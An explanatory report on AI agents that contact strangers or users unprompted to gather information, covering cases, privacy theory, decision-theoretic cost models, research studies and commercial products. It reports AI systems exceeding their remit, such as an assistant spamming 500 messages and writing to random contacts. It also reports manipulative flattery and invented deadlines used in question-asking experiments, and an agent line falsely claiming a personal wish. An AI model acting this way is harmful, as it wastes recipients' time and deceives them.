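# AI systems that contact people to gather information: risks and governance

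## What does it mean for an AI system to contact people for information?

AI systems that contact people to gather information email, call or message someone who has not contacted them first, and ask that person a question. The question may be as simple as when a shop closes. The operator then uses the answer, for example to finish an errand for a customer, compile statistics or sell something. Some systems add the answer to their own store of knowledge. Chatbots have accustomed people to asking the questions instead.

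In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, Jay describes a typical message of the newer kind. Jay makes DB Pro, a program for working with databases, and on 18 August 2026 mentioned on the forum Hacker News that two users had switched to it from a rival product. An AI agent doing marketing for a company called Organ found the comment among more than a thousand in the thread, read the DB Pro website, noticed a 40% discount there and tracked down Jay's email address. Its message identified the sender as an AI and ended by asking whether the discount was "doing pricing work" or making up for a lack of time to find customers.

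Jay knows the answer to that question, which isn't on any web page. The email was also a sales pitch, and the question may have been meant mainly to start a conversation, but a reply would still have given Organ useful information.

### Who is asking whom

Organ's email is an example of AI-initiated contact, which is a message, call or question from an AI system to a person who did not start the exchange. It is also an information request, which is AI-initiated contact meant to get an answer that the system or its operator will use. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and sets its goal and permissions. The recipient is the person contacted, who may be the system's own user or a stranger. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or an email account. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) describes agents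 as usually built from a language model combined with memory, planning and tools. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model, and it may have no part in how an operator uses that model.

In an Irish case, different parties held these roles. According to The Guinndex's *Press Kit* (2026), an AI engineer and former pub owner named Matt Cortland built a voice agent called Rachel, which rang more than 3,000 pubs over the St Patrick's Day weekend of March 2026 to ask the price of a pint of Guinness. Cortland was the operator and decided whom to ring, Rachel was the agent, and the bar staff were the recipients. ElevenLabs supplied the voice platform, and Anthropic's model Claude extracted the prices from the transcripts.

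In other cases, a recipient can struggle to identify any operator. In *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life*, Horgan (2026) reproduces an exchange with "Wren", an agent on iLands, a platform where agents can have their own email addresses. Wren offered the science writer a research brief for $30. When Horgan asked who employed it, Wren replied that nobody did. It said that a human had "awakened" it but did not direct its work, and that the fee would pay for the computing that kept it running. Somebody still started the agent and left it with an email account and permission to sell, so it has an operator in the sense above, but Horgan had no way of telling who that was. A similar pitch from iLands prompted Kgomo to argue, in *When the Senders Are Machines*, that a recipient needs to know who authorised the contact and who can be held accountable for what follows.

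Plenty of software asks questions without falling under these definitions. When someone tells a chatbot to book a flight and it replies "From which airport?", it is asking a clarifying question to complete that person's own request. *YIELD* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) draws the line by whose goal the conversation serves. An ordinary assistant follows its user's agenda, while an "information elicitation agent" works for an outside institution, much as a journalist or a judge does, and uses conversation to get facts from the respondent. To train models for this, De Lima and Yang assembled 2,281 real human dialogues from oral histories, academic interviews, journalism and court hearings. These average 171 turns, against 13 to 20 in the older task-oriented collections used for comparison. An interviewer can nearly always find something else worth asking, whereas an assistant has no need for more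 clarifying questions once the request is clear.

Whose goal a question serves is separate from who started the exchange, though. An elicitation agent could well wait for people to open a chat with it. If the flight-booking system messages the user unprompted the next morning to ask what they think of a rival airline, both conditions hold and the message is an information request.

### Four kinds of contact

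How a recipient is likely to see a message depends mostly on two facts. The first is whether the recipient is the system's own user or a stranger. The second is whether a person told the system to contact that recipient or that kind of recipient (requested contact), or the system itself chose whether to write and to whom (agent-chosen contact).

| | Requested contact | Agent-chosen contact |
|---|---|---|
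| The system's own user | A news digest that an engineer told his assistant to email him at 5:30 every morning | A companion program that wakes on a timer and may or may not message its silent user |
| A stranger | Rachel ringing pubs on Cortland's instructions | Organ's agent writing to Jay |

Chris Boyd, the engineer with the digest, set it up in January 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. The digest contains no questions for Boyd, so it is AI-initiated contact but not an information request. Boyd also gave the agent access to iMessage, and it then sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and wrote to random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Because a single program can produce all four kinds of message, the table sorts messages rather than programs.

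In the right-hand column, "chose" means only that the code leaves a decision open and the model's output fills it. Feng and colleagues read the code of twelve open-source projects, including companions (systems that act as a friend or partner) and work assistants, and found the same mechanism in both. A timer wakes the model while the user is away, and the model then outputs a decision to update its notes, do nothing, or send a message. Assistants usually write because a task is unfinished, while for companions the relationship itself is often reason enough. The researchers also interviewed ten companion users who had built or modified such systems themselves. Those who had built the timers still felt that "the wake-up was theirs, the choice was the agent's".

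Requests can come from a customer or from the system's operator. A customer who searches Google for a hair salon or a garage can tap "Have AI check pricing", and an automated system then contacts several businesses for them. Google also calls businesses on its own initiative to confirm opening hours or stock. These calls count as requested because Google, as the operator, decided what kind of business to call and what to ask.

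When an AI agent chooses to contact a stranger, outsiders mostly have to rely on the message's own account of where it came from. The security writer Bruce Schneier posted two such emails in September 2026, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The sender of the first described itself as an instance of Claude and said its operator had given it a server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to bring the wallet to $10. It listed three rules, one of which forbade it to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. If that account is true, a person set the goal and the limits, and the agent alone chose Schneier. A reader objected that people sometimes pose as autonomous AI for effect. "Possibly", Schneier answered, adding that both emails read like machine writing. The text of an email can't establish much more than that. The philosopher Henry Shevlin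 posted about a similar message and, Fast Company reported, soon heard from more agents with follow-up questions.

### What becomes of the answer

An operator can use an answer in three ways. The first is to finish a task, as when Google passes a salon's price to the customer who wanted it. The second is research or marketing. The Guinndex, Cortland's public index of pint prices, is a kind of research, while Organ's question was marketing. Journalism also belongs in this group. Kgomo excerpts a screenshot of an email in which "Sam Ellis", a self-described AI journalist, questions the Oxford researcher Toby Ord about agents that ask researchers for help or funding. The sender promised that a human reviewed decisions about publication, but Kgomo points out that this does not mean a human approved contacting Ord.

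The third use is to improve the system. Baez Santamaria, Wang and Vossen (2024) built an early proof of concept in *Knowledge acquisition for dialogue agents using reinforcement learning on graph representations*. Their agent turns what a person says into small statements, such as "Diana, lives in, Paris", and stores each one with its source and how certain that source seemed. It then searches the stored statements for eight kinds of pattern, such as gaps and contradictions, and picks one as the subject of its next remark to draw out more information. A learning algorithm rewards each choice by how much the store has improved, measured for instance by the number of claims in it. The reward does not depend on whether the user enjoyed the conversation. The agent does not start conversations, but the same method would suit a system that did.

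The person who answers has reason to care how the answer will be used. When Rachel rang Doogies, a pub in Northern Ireland, the bartender quoted "Twenty-five pound" and then offered a fiver if the caller was coming in for a drink. It was a joke, but people do fit their answers to whoever they think is asking. According to the Guinndex, Rachel introduced the call as research for a price comparison list, but Tech.eu's *Meet Rachel* (2026) reports that only a handful of people seemed to realise that the caller was an AI. A customer who hears that a pint costs €10 may drink elsewhere that night, whereas the Guinndex published that figure and named The Auld Dubliner as its most expensive pub. If an answer enters a system's own knowledge, the system can also repeat it in unrelated conversations, to people whom the person who gave it will never meet.

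Some answers also contain personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. That definition looks fairly secure, because White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that the member states want to keep it while they amend other parts of the EU's digital rules. The price of a pint is not personal data, but a record of who quoted it and what they said can be. The Guinndex press release was edited in August 2026, five months after it was issued, to remove quotations that identified pub staff. Google records its calls to businesses, so even a call about opening hours produces a recording of the voice of the person who answers.

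### Contextual integrity

That definition sets out which facts the law covers, but it does not explain why passing a fact along can wrong someone who gave it freely. To explain that, many privacy scholars use contextual integrity, a theory Nissenbaum first set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) in response to public surveillance. The theory holds that privacy depends on whether information flows by the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, and has little to do with secrecy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) specifies such a norm by five things: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes (in confidence, for example). Changing one of the five may turn an innocent flow into a violation. For example, a landlord may ask a prospective tenant about money,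 but colleagues do not ask each other what they earn, even when they are friends.

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems that remember. In its example, someone shares health details with an assistant to get advice, and the assistant later uses them while drafting an email to a colleague. The assistant was entitled to hold the information, but it was wrong to carry it from one setting into another. An agent that collects a stranger's answers for one purpose and keeps them for the next can wrong that stranger in the same way.

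Contextual integrity also explains part of Jay's complaint. Every fact in Organ's email was public, but Jay objected that posting on Hacker News is an invitation to talk there and "not an invitation to use my inbox". Nissenbaum likewise rejects the defence that information can be used anywhere once it is public. The rest of the complaint falls outside the theory, which concerns what happens to information. An unwanted email also takes up the recipient's time, whatever its sender knew.

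A harder problem is that AI-initiated contact has few settled norms. Kgomo, reading the iLands pitch, "did not know what social convention applied". *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may turn one instruction into actions across several services at once, so it is hard to say in advance which setting's norms apply. Contextual integrity theory has a two-step procedure for new cases, which Diamantis describes in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*. The first step is to find the nearest familiar setting, as scholars did when they compared search engines to public libraries, and check whether the new flow of information breaks its norms. If it does, the second step is to ask whether the flow still serves the purposes of that setting or wider moral and political values. Diamantis thinks this procedure would favour companies in court, because each step leaves room for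 argument and companies can pay for more of it. The same worry applies to AI-initiated contact, since Organ could compare its email to a consultant's pitch, Jay could compare it to spam, and the outcome would depend mostly on which comparison was chosen.

### What asking gains and what it costs

An AI system that cannot ask people for information has to guess or rely on what somebody has already written down, and often nobody has written down what it needs. Fortune (2026) reported that Ireland's Central Statistics Office stopped tracking the price of the country's most popular beer in 2011. Web searches could not have rebuilt the series. Rachel's calls reached 2,052 people who picked up, of whom more than 1,000 gave a price, and the resulting index put the average pint at €5.95. One of the publicans, Pat Hayes of Thurles, did not know that the caller was an AI but approved of the project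 anyway, because customers like to know what they will pay. More routine calls are useful for the same reason, since whoever is at a salon's desk knows the current price and can give it over the phone.

This must be weighed against the time it takes from everyone who answers. About half of the people who picked up for Rachel gave no price. If each answered call took one minute, bar staff spent about 34 hours in total on one man's index, during one of their busiest weekends of the year. Cortland apologised to "everyone I tortured". Email is similarly lopsided because, as Jay complains, it has become far easier to send but no easier to read. Better writing may even take up more of the reader's time. Kgomo can dismiss a generic pitch after half a sentence, but a plausible criticism of one's own project takes thought, and hundreds of senders can now each produce one.

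The other harm is exposure. It affects the bartender whose joke ends up in a press release and, if Jay is right, will eventually affect everyone. On his view, people who learn that each useful detail they post will attract a sales email will post fewer of them, leaving the agents with less information to use. Operators can reduce some of this harm. Google limits repeat calls for the same information, avoids calling late at night or early in the morning, and lets businesses opt out. The Guinndex now has a notice for machines, "We don't take calls from AI agents", on its own press page.

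## How does an AI system decide whom to ask, and when?

People set Google's limits on repeat and late-night calls in advance. Within such limits, the software still has to decide when to make contact, whom to contact and what to ask. A chatbot never has to decide when to make contact. A language model produces text only when another program runs it, and in a chatbot that program waits for the user to type. A system that contacts people first needs a different trigger.

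### What sets the system going

The simplest trigger is a schedule. Chris Boyd's assistant sent its news digest at a set time, 5:30. The timers that Feng and colleagues found only activate the model, which may then send nothing.

Other systems wait for an event. A program watches an inbox, a forum or a price list and runs the model when something there changes. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) uses an early example, LookOut, to show how software might share the initiative with its user. LookOut was an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. Whenever the user opened an email, it analysed the text and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. If the likelihood was high enough, an animated character could pop up and offer to help.

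An agent can also have a standing goal, which means the surrounding program keeps running the model until it reaches the goal or runs out of time. The self-described Claude agent that emailed Bruce Schneier had 24 hours to reach its target. If its account is true, the model came up with the step of writing to a security expert without a schedule or incoming message to prompt it.

How much the operator knows in advance depends on the trigger. An operator who sets a schedule knows when the message will go out and usually who will get it. With an event trigger, the operator knows at least what kind of occasion will prompt a message. An operator who sets only a goal may first hear of a contact when the recipient complains, so standing goals are the most likely source of messages that an agent itself chooses to send to strangers.

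### Charging for interruption

After a trigger, the system still has to decide whether to contact someone. Recent work on proactive agents still cites Horvitz's approach, which weighs the expected benefit of interrupting a person against the disruption it causes.

LookOut first turned each opened email into a probability, using a text classifier that had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. It then had three options: do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead and draft an appointment. Each option had a utility (a value between 0 and 1) for the case where the user wanted help and another for the case where the user did not. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the expected utility of asking is

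EU(ask) = p × u(ask, help wanted) + (1 − p) × u(ask, help unwanted)

and the other two options have formulas of the same shape. LookOut picked whichever option came out highest. Some made-up utilities show how the rule behaves:

| | User wants help | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Go ahead | 1 | 0 |

With these figures, the system should keep quiet when p is below one third, ask when p is between one third and 0.8, and go ahead when p is higher. Suppose the user is deep in other work, so that a needless question scores 0.5 instead of 0.8. Asking is now the best option only when p is between about 0.56 and 0.71. The system should therefore require a higher probability that the user wants help before it asks, but a lower one before it goes ahead without asking.

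Timing also matters. Horvitz recorded how long people looked at an email before opening the calendar themselves, found that they took longer over longer messages (up to a point), and had LookOut delay its offer to match. If the user ignored the offer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) treats timing as a trade-off between interrupting someone now and delivering the message late.

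LookOut interrupts the same person it helps, so a designer who wants to please that user has to account for both the help and the annoyance. When an agent writes to a stranger, the operator gets the help while the stranger is annoyed, and the stranger's utility is included in the calculation only if someone adds it.

### What an answer is worth

In LookOut, designers or users set the utility of asking by hand. Decision theory offers a way to calculate it as the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if a question is answered first. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this concept to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

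Suppose an agent has to hire one of two equally good halls. Hall A costs $100. Hall B lists no price, but the agent thinks it is equally likely to cost $76 or $124. Without asking, the agent can expect to pay $100 whichever hall it picks. If it learns B's price first, it can hire B at $76 or choose A if B costs $124. It then pays $88 on average, so the answer is worth $12. If B were equally likely to cost $110 or $130, the agent would be just as unsure of the price, but the answer would be worth nothing because A would be cheaper either way.

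Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the general rule for a question q as

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is what the agent currently believes, V(b) is the expected value of the best decision given those beliefs, y is a possible answer, and b_y is what the agent would believe after hearing it. The sum covers all possible answers, weighting each by its probability. The agent subtracts the cost of asking, c, from this value and asks the question with the largest remainder. If no remainder is above zero, it stops asking and decides.

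The whole rule depends on what goes into c.

### Four emails or twenty-five

Suppose nobody at Hall B picks up the phone, but the agent has found the email addresses of people who hired the hall in the past. Each email has an independent 20% chance of getting the price. Sending one costs the operator $0.01, and reading one takes $1 worth of the recipient's time.

The nth email is useful only if all the earlier ones fail, which happens with probability 0.8^(n−1), so its expected value is 12 × 0.2 × 0.8^(n−1) = 2.40 × 0.8^(n−1) dollars. This is $1.23 for the fourth email and $0.98 for the fifth. If the sender counts the recipients' time, each email costs $1.01 and it should stop after four. A sender that counts only its own cost of one cent should stop after the twenty-fifth email, which is worth 1.1 cents, because the twenty-sixth is worth only 0.9 cents.

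| | 4 emails | 25 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the price | 59% | 99.6% |
| Expected value of the answer | $7.08 | $11.95 |
| Cost to the operator | $0.04 | $0.25 |
| Cost to the recipients | $4.00 | $25.00 |
| Net gain to the operator | $7.04 | $11.70 |
| Net gain to everyone | $3.04 | −$13.30 |

The extra 21 emails bring the operator $4.66 and cost strangers $21. A more capable agent would not fix this, because 25 emails is the best number for the operator. Changing that number would require changing the operator's costs, for instance by charging senders for the attention they use.

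The example assumes that all the emails go out together. If the agent instead sends one at a time and emails the next person only if the previous one doesn't answer, each new email is worth the full $2.40, because the agent still doesn't have the price. Getting a reply takes five emails on average. That leaves everyone together $6.95 better off and the operator $11.95 better off, slightly more than the operator gets from sending 25 at once. So a selfish sender should also prefer to wait, as long as the answer keeps its value in the meantime. An agent with 24 hours to reach a target may not have time to wait.

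The same arithmetic also applies to whom to ask. An email is worth sending if the chance of an answer, times $12, exceeds its cost. A sender that includes the recipient's time in that cost would email only people with at least a one in twelve chance of answering, while a sender that counts only its own cent would email anyone with at least a one in 1,200 chance, which could be a very long list of people loosely connected to Hall B.

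### Doing the sum with a language model

A real agent seldom has figures this tidy. Dong and colleagues get theirs from the model itself. They prompt it to assign probabilities to the things the user might want, propose a few multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, predict how the user would answer each, and re-estimate the probabilities after each predicted answer.

A common shortcut is for the agent to ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold, which ignores the stakes. In a guessing game that mixed animals (1 point for a right answer) with medical diagnoses (10 points), with a penalty of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information method scored 14.14 and the best-tuned threshold 11.49. Across four kinds of task, including flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, all of the method's estimates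 come from the same model, so a model that misjudges what people want will also misjudge which questions are worth asking.

An AI system often does better to look information up than to ask a person. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) analyses 19,022 steps from a test of customer-service agents and finds that 89.1% concerned information the agent could find for itself, such as a store's records, while 10.9% concerned something only the user knew. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also puts a value on acting first and letting the user fix any mistake, which can be less trouble than a question if the mistake is easy to undo.

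An agent may also have work to do while it waits for an answer. In an experiment in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent must choose the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver in time, but the person who delegated the job has not stated the deadline. The agent can search six documents for the deadline, ask the person, or extract quotes and work out costs, which do not depend on the deadline. Several such agents share one person's attention, so somebody must also decide which agent's question that person answers.

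*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures the burden that questions place on the person answering them. Each question counts as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable because the user had already given the answer or the agent could have looked it up. Another language model assigns the scores. Two human annotators then compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the higher-scoring conversation more tiring 75% of the time. Avoidable questions accounted for the difference, and the length of the questions hardly mattered.

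Eight models then handled customer-service tasks with simulated users. Without a limit, they asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Caps of one, two and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36% respectively, and kept between 86% and 94% of the task score. But the models could earn much of that score without asking anything. Of the improvement that came from asking, the caps kept only 49%, 71% and 80%.

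Softer limits did little. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by 16%, and a gate adapted from Dong and colleagues' method did not reduce it at all. The gate compares how much a question would reveal about the user's needs with a fixed threshold but leaves out how much the final decision would improve, so it only partly tests the original method. With a cap in place, reviewing each proposed question alongside a record of everything the user had already said reduced the demand by another 13%.

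The models also differed greatly in how well they asked questions. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the better a model asks, the more questions it should be allowed. That is reasonable for an assistant whose user benefits from the answers, but not for one that questions strangers, who get nothing from a well-chosen question except perhaps less to read.

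### Learning by asking strangers

In all of these studies, the system uses the answer for one task. In active learning, the model instead picks the questions whose answers would improve it most. Researchers have mostly developed these methods by assuming an "oracle" that answers every question. Li (2016), in *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, trained a conversational program that improved by asking a teacher questions and learned when to ask. Baez Santamaria and colleagues later argued that agents should treat their users as sources of knowledge as well as seekers of it.

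Strangers on the internet can't be relied on for answers, and most will ignore a dull question from an unknown account. *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an early AI system designed around this problem, which improved itself by questioning strangers on Instagram for eight months. The agent commented on people's public photos with questions such as "What kind of flowers are in the vase?" and used the answers to train a model that answers questions about images.

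The agent learned by trial and error to maximise a reward with two parts:

R = α × R_interaction + (1 − α) × R_knowledge, with α between 0 and 1

R_knowledge measures how uncertain the image model is. If the model cannot yet recognise deer, a question about a deer earns a high reward, which shrinks as people identify deer for it. R_interaction estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a question under a particular photo is to get an informative reply. It comes from a classifier that the researchers kept retraining on the agent's record of past questions, which counted a question as a success if it had brought in new information and as a failure otherwise.

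The weight α sets the balance between the two rewards, from zero, where only knowledge counts and the system does ordinary active learning, to one, where only replies count. Krishna and colleagues ran an agent at each extreme, an agent that combined the rewards, and a baseline agent that also used both but could compose questions freely from the whole vocabulary. The other agents chose from a compressed range of questions modelled on exchanges between people, which kept the wording sensible.

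| Agent | Reward | Informative replies at the end | Accuracy of the image model at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Both parts | 33% | 39.4% |
| Active learning | Knowledge only | 12.3% | 31.4% |
| Reply-seeking | Interaction only | Highest of the four | No real improvement |
| Baseline | Both parts, free wording | 6% | No useful data |

One sentence in the paper swaps the 6% and 12.3% figures, but the paper's separate descriptions of the two agents match the table.

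The share of the combined agent's questions that got informative replies rose from 22% to 33%. Over 236,000 questions, it collected about 70,000 such replies. When the researchers paid people to reword its questions, the rate reached 37%, so by the end the agent was nearly as good at getting answers as a human editor. Krishna and colleagues report a 112% gain in recognition accuracy, but the accuracies they give, 18.13% at the start and 39.44% at the end, imply a gain of about 118%. Their 25.6% lead over active learning is also relative, and equals eight percentage points.

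The other agents failed in different ways. The active-learning agent drifted towards long, hard questions, such as whether some tools suited a left-handed or a right-handed person, and people stopped replying. The reply-seeking agent asked about little except colours and the time of day, which people like to be asked about, so the image model learned almost nothing. The baseline agent produced gibberish, got fewer replies, and then had less to learn from, until the researchers shut it down. The combined agent moved towards questions that people can answer at a glance ("Is that a bear?", "What are the light posts made of?") and away from counting and "why" questions.

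This agent didn't choose the strangers it wrote to. According to the paper, the system drew photos at random and whoever had posted the photo got the question, although Stanford HAI's *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022) states that the agent decides whom to interact with. The agent chose only the question's subject and wording. It had less freedom in choosing whom to ask than Organ's agent, which picked Jay itself.

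The researchers took several precautions. Stanford's ethics board approved the study after an expedited review. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, checked every question before it was sent and rejected any that might offend. Each question opened with the line "We are a computer science research project", which also appeared on the account's profile. Krishna and colleagues describe this as identifying the agent as an AI research project, though the line mentions neither AI nor a machine. People learned through a direct message, 48 hours after the question, that their answers would train an AI agent and how they could withdraw their reply. In a separate comparison, identifying the sender as an AI agent made no statistically detectable difference to the response rate, so disclosing this from the start would probably have done the study little harm.

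### What a reward for replies teaches

Krishna and colleagues describe the interaction reward as a way for the agent to learn a community's social norms. It does capture something recipients care about, since the combined agent bothered far fewer people for the same amount of information. It posted between three and four questions for every informative reply, compared with about nine for the active-learning agent.

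But the reward depends only on whether people answered, so an agent trained this way learns what people will answer, which can be quite different from what they have agreed to. A reply counts as a success even if the person answered out of politeness and would have objected had they known the purpose, or withdrew their answer two days later. Someone who was glad to be asked but too busy to reply counts as a failure.

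An earlier Instagram experiment by some of the same researchers suggests where such a reward could lead. In *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction*, Krishna, Gordon and colleagues (2021) asked the same question about each type of photo ("Where is this place?" for travel photos, for example) but varied the text around it. They used nine strategies from social psychology, including complimenting the photo, complimenting the poster's expertise, claiming a shared interest, inventing a deadline and giving an irrelevant reason. The question alone got an informative reply 15.8% of the time. The four strategies that a model tailored to each photo averaged 58.1%, and praising the poster's expertise reached 72.9%. The invented deadline got 24.6%.

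These numbers come from 100 posts per strategy, and the researchers supplied the strategies, so the software did not discover flattery itself. Its component for choosing among the strategies was designed to learn from replies and silence, but to save time the researchers trained it on the judgments of paid workers. Nothing in that design favours an honest opening over a dishonest one that works better. One of the generated lines was "I would like to visit this place", which is untrue of any program. The researchers warned that automation could influence people's emotions and behaviour on a much larger scale than one person can, and recommended that such agents keep identifying themselves as bots.

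### Training agents to ask

Newer training methods mostly reward a question for what it leads to. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) cites methods from 2025 that simulate the conversation after a question or compare a clarifying question with a direct answer. Other methods reward a question for the effort it saves the user. Levy and colleagues' own method, from September 2026, focuses on the content of the questions, and they distinguish two directions an agent can take.

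In one example, a customer wants to change the boots in an order to size 8 and gives only a name and a ZIP code. The request already implies that the agent needs the customer's account, and looking it up unasked is horizontal proactivity. The account lists an order, which shows the agent which boots to look for in size 8. Following up needs that only come to light through earlier findings is vertical proactivity. An untrained agent asked the customer for an email address and order number sixteen times and never changed the boots.

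The method splits the agent into a "questioner", which at each step either asks one question or stops, and a "drafter", which writes the findings into a draft. The researchers train only the questioner. They go back to one step in a recorded run, generate eight alternative questions, and let the run continue from each. They then train the questioner to prefer questions that led to the required evidence sooner. This training works only on tasks where the researchers already know what evidence the agent needs, so they used puzzles that take several lookups to solve.

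On the puzzles that needed the longest chains of lookups, the trained model found 89.5% of the required evidence, against 78.3% for the same model without the training and with the same number of questions. Levy and colleagues also tested it, without further training, in a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. It completed 34% of tasks, up from 13% before training, and asked roughly one fewer question per conversation. The trained model also did better than a model fifteen times its size, which completed 17%, and it needed fewer follow-up messages from the customer. The shop test had only 25 tasks, and on the puzzles the extra evidence did not yet produce detectably better answers.

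Most of the "questions" in this study are searches of records, which makes the result more encouraging for people who would rather be left alone. Agents sometimes question people instead of looking things up properly, and training can reduce this. But an agent that can follow a customer's name to an account and then to an order could use the same skill on people, working out from one person's answer whom to write to next.

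Teaching the model when to stop was harder than teaching it to ask. When Levy and colleagues trained it only to prefer better questions, it tended to stop before it had all the evidence. When they added examples in which continuing was right, it kept asking in more than half of the cases where it already had all the evidence. An unnecessary database search costs a fraction of a cent, but an unnecessary question to a person gives them another message to read. Levy and colleagues define the "better" question as the one that finds more evidence, whether or not people like it. Two human raters agreed with the training rule about which of two questions was better only about two thirds of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing.

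Levy and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, tested their agents only on simulated customers, whose behaviour can change the result. With GPT-6 Astra and a cap of one question, Zhang and colleagues' second look at each question raised the task score by 11.7 points when simulated users disclosed only what the agent asked for. It lowered the score by 2.5 points when the users followed the tests' original instructions. Nobody knows which behaviour is closer to how real people answer.

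## Which products and services already do this?

Several large companies already run AI systems that initiate contact with people. OpenAI's assistants text their own users, Google's automated callers phone shops and restaurants, and Anthropic has questioned tens of thousands of people with an interviewer built on Claude. People contacted by these systems might want to know what triggers the contact, who gets it, what the system asks, whether it identifies itself as an AI, how to stop it and where the answers go. The companies explain some of these points much more fully than others.

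### Assistants that write to their own users

OpenAI built Pulse for subscribers to its Pro plan. It researched topics overnight and delivered short visual summaries in the morning. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, Pulse chose the topics from the user's past chats, saved memories and, with permission, Gmail and Google Calendar. For example, someone who had once asked about an urban garden might receive advice on tomato varieties.

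The summaries mostly gave information, but Pulse also collected some, and could do so even when a summary contained no question. Users could rate a summary with a thumbs up or down, or tell Pulse what to look into the next day, and this feedback shaped later topics. If the setting "Improve the model for everyone" was on, OpenAI also used their conversations from Pulse to improve ChatGPT, though it kept the contents of Gmail and Calendar out of training.

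OpenAI has decided to retire Pulse in favour of scheduled tasks, because it found that people get the most out of such features when they can steer them. Pulse picked what to show users each morning, although they could make requests. With a scheduled task, the user writes the instruction and sets the time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) record that in August 2026, users on the paid Plus and Pro plans also gained tasks that run when something happens, such as a new email in Gmail or a new message in a Slack channel. Free users can have three active tasks, each running at most once a day.

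Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, leave more to the model. A dot is an agent with its own cloud computer. Its user gives it a goal, connects apps to it and decides what it may do alone. While the user is away, the dot reads through those apps for ways to help. From 28 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Pro users in the US could start getting texts from their dots, which write "proactively with updates that may be relevant for you". The user has to set up texting first. The dot can text only that user, and nobody else can text the dot. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that Plus subscribers worldwide could have a dot too.

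In OpenAI's examples, a dot often needs only its user's approval. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) relays the company's story of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. In another example, a dot notices that a recently bought TV now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and waits for approval before requesting a refund. Asking for that approval is an information request under the definition used here, but it is easy to justify because the person interrupted is also the person who would get the $300. Horvitz's method was designed for this situation.

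The invoice, however, went to a publication that had not signed up for a dot. OpenAI also suggests that a dot could help rearrange shifts at a volunteer event or "keep looking for leads" for a small business, and either job could involve asking questions of people other than the user. The limit on texting does not cover messages that a dot sends through other apps. For actions in general, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules that the user can set and a separate check before the dot acts.

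User approval is a good safeguard against sending an invoice to the wrong client, but it does less to protect the people who receive the messages. A user asked to approve 25 emails about the price of a hall has the same reason to say yes as the operator in the earlier example, because other people will spend the time reading them.

### Messages meant to bring users back

Meta has tested unprompted messages from the custom chatbots that people make in its AI Studio, which have their own personalities and memories. In July 2025 Business Insider reported, from leaked documents, that Meta was working with the data-labelling firm Alignerr to train these bots to write to users first. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* gives the project's internal name as "Project Omni". One sample bot, "The Maestro of Movie Magic", would ask users about their favourite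 new soundtracks or offer suggestions for a film night.

Meta confirmed to TechCrunch that it was testing bots that send users follow-up messages, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*. A bot could follow up only if the user had started a conversation in the previous 14 days and had sent it at least five messages. The Decoder adds that a bot could send only one follow-up and that the project was meant to increase engagement.

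Considering whether a message would still succeed if the reply were useless helps show whether it is meant to get information or attention. Google's call to a shop fails if the shop gives the wrong closing time. The Maestro's message works even if the user only answers "not really, why?", because the conversation has started again. The reply-seeking agent in the Instagram study similarly got plenty of replies but gathered little information.

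Meta's bots remember what users tell them, so the Maestro could bring up a user's favourite soundtrack later. Its question about soundtracks is therefore a request for information as well as a nudge, and the user can't easily tell which purpose matters more to Meta. The five-message rule protects people who tried a bot once and left, but not those who already talk to bots a great deal, who are also the most likely to answer.

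### Google's calls to businesses

When Google asks for a business's closing time, it needs the correct answer. The calls it makes on behalf of customers follow different rules from its checks on its own listings.

| | Calls for a customer | Checks on Google's listings |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A request in Google Search or Maps | Google wants to confirm a detail |
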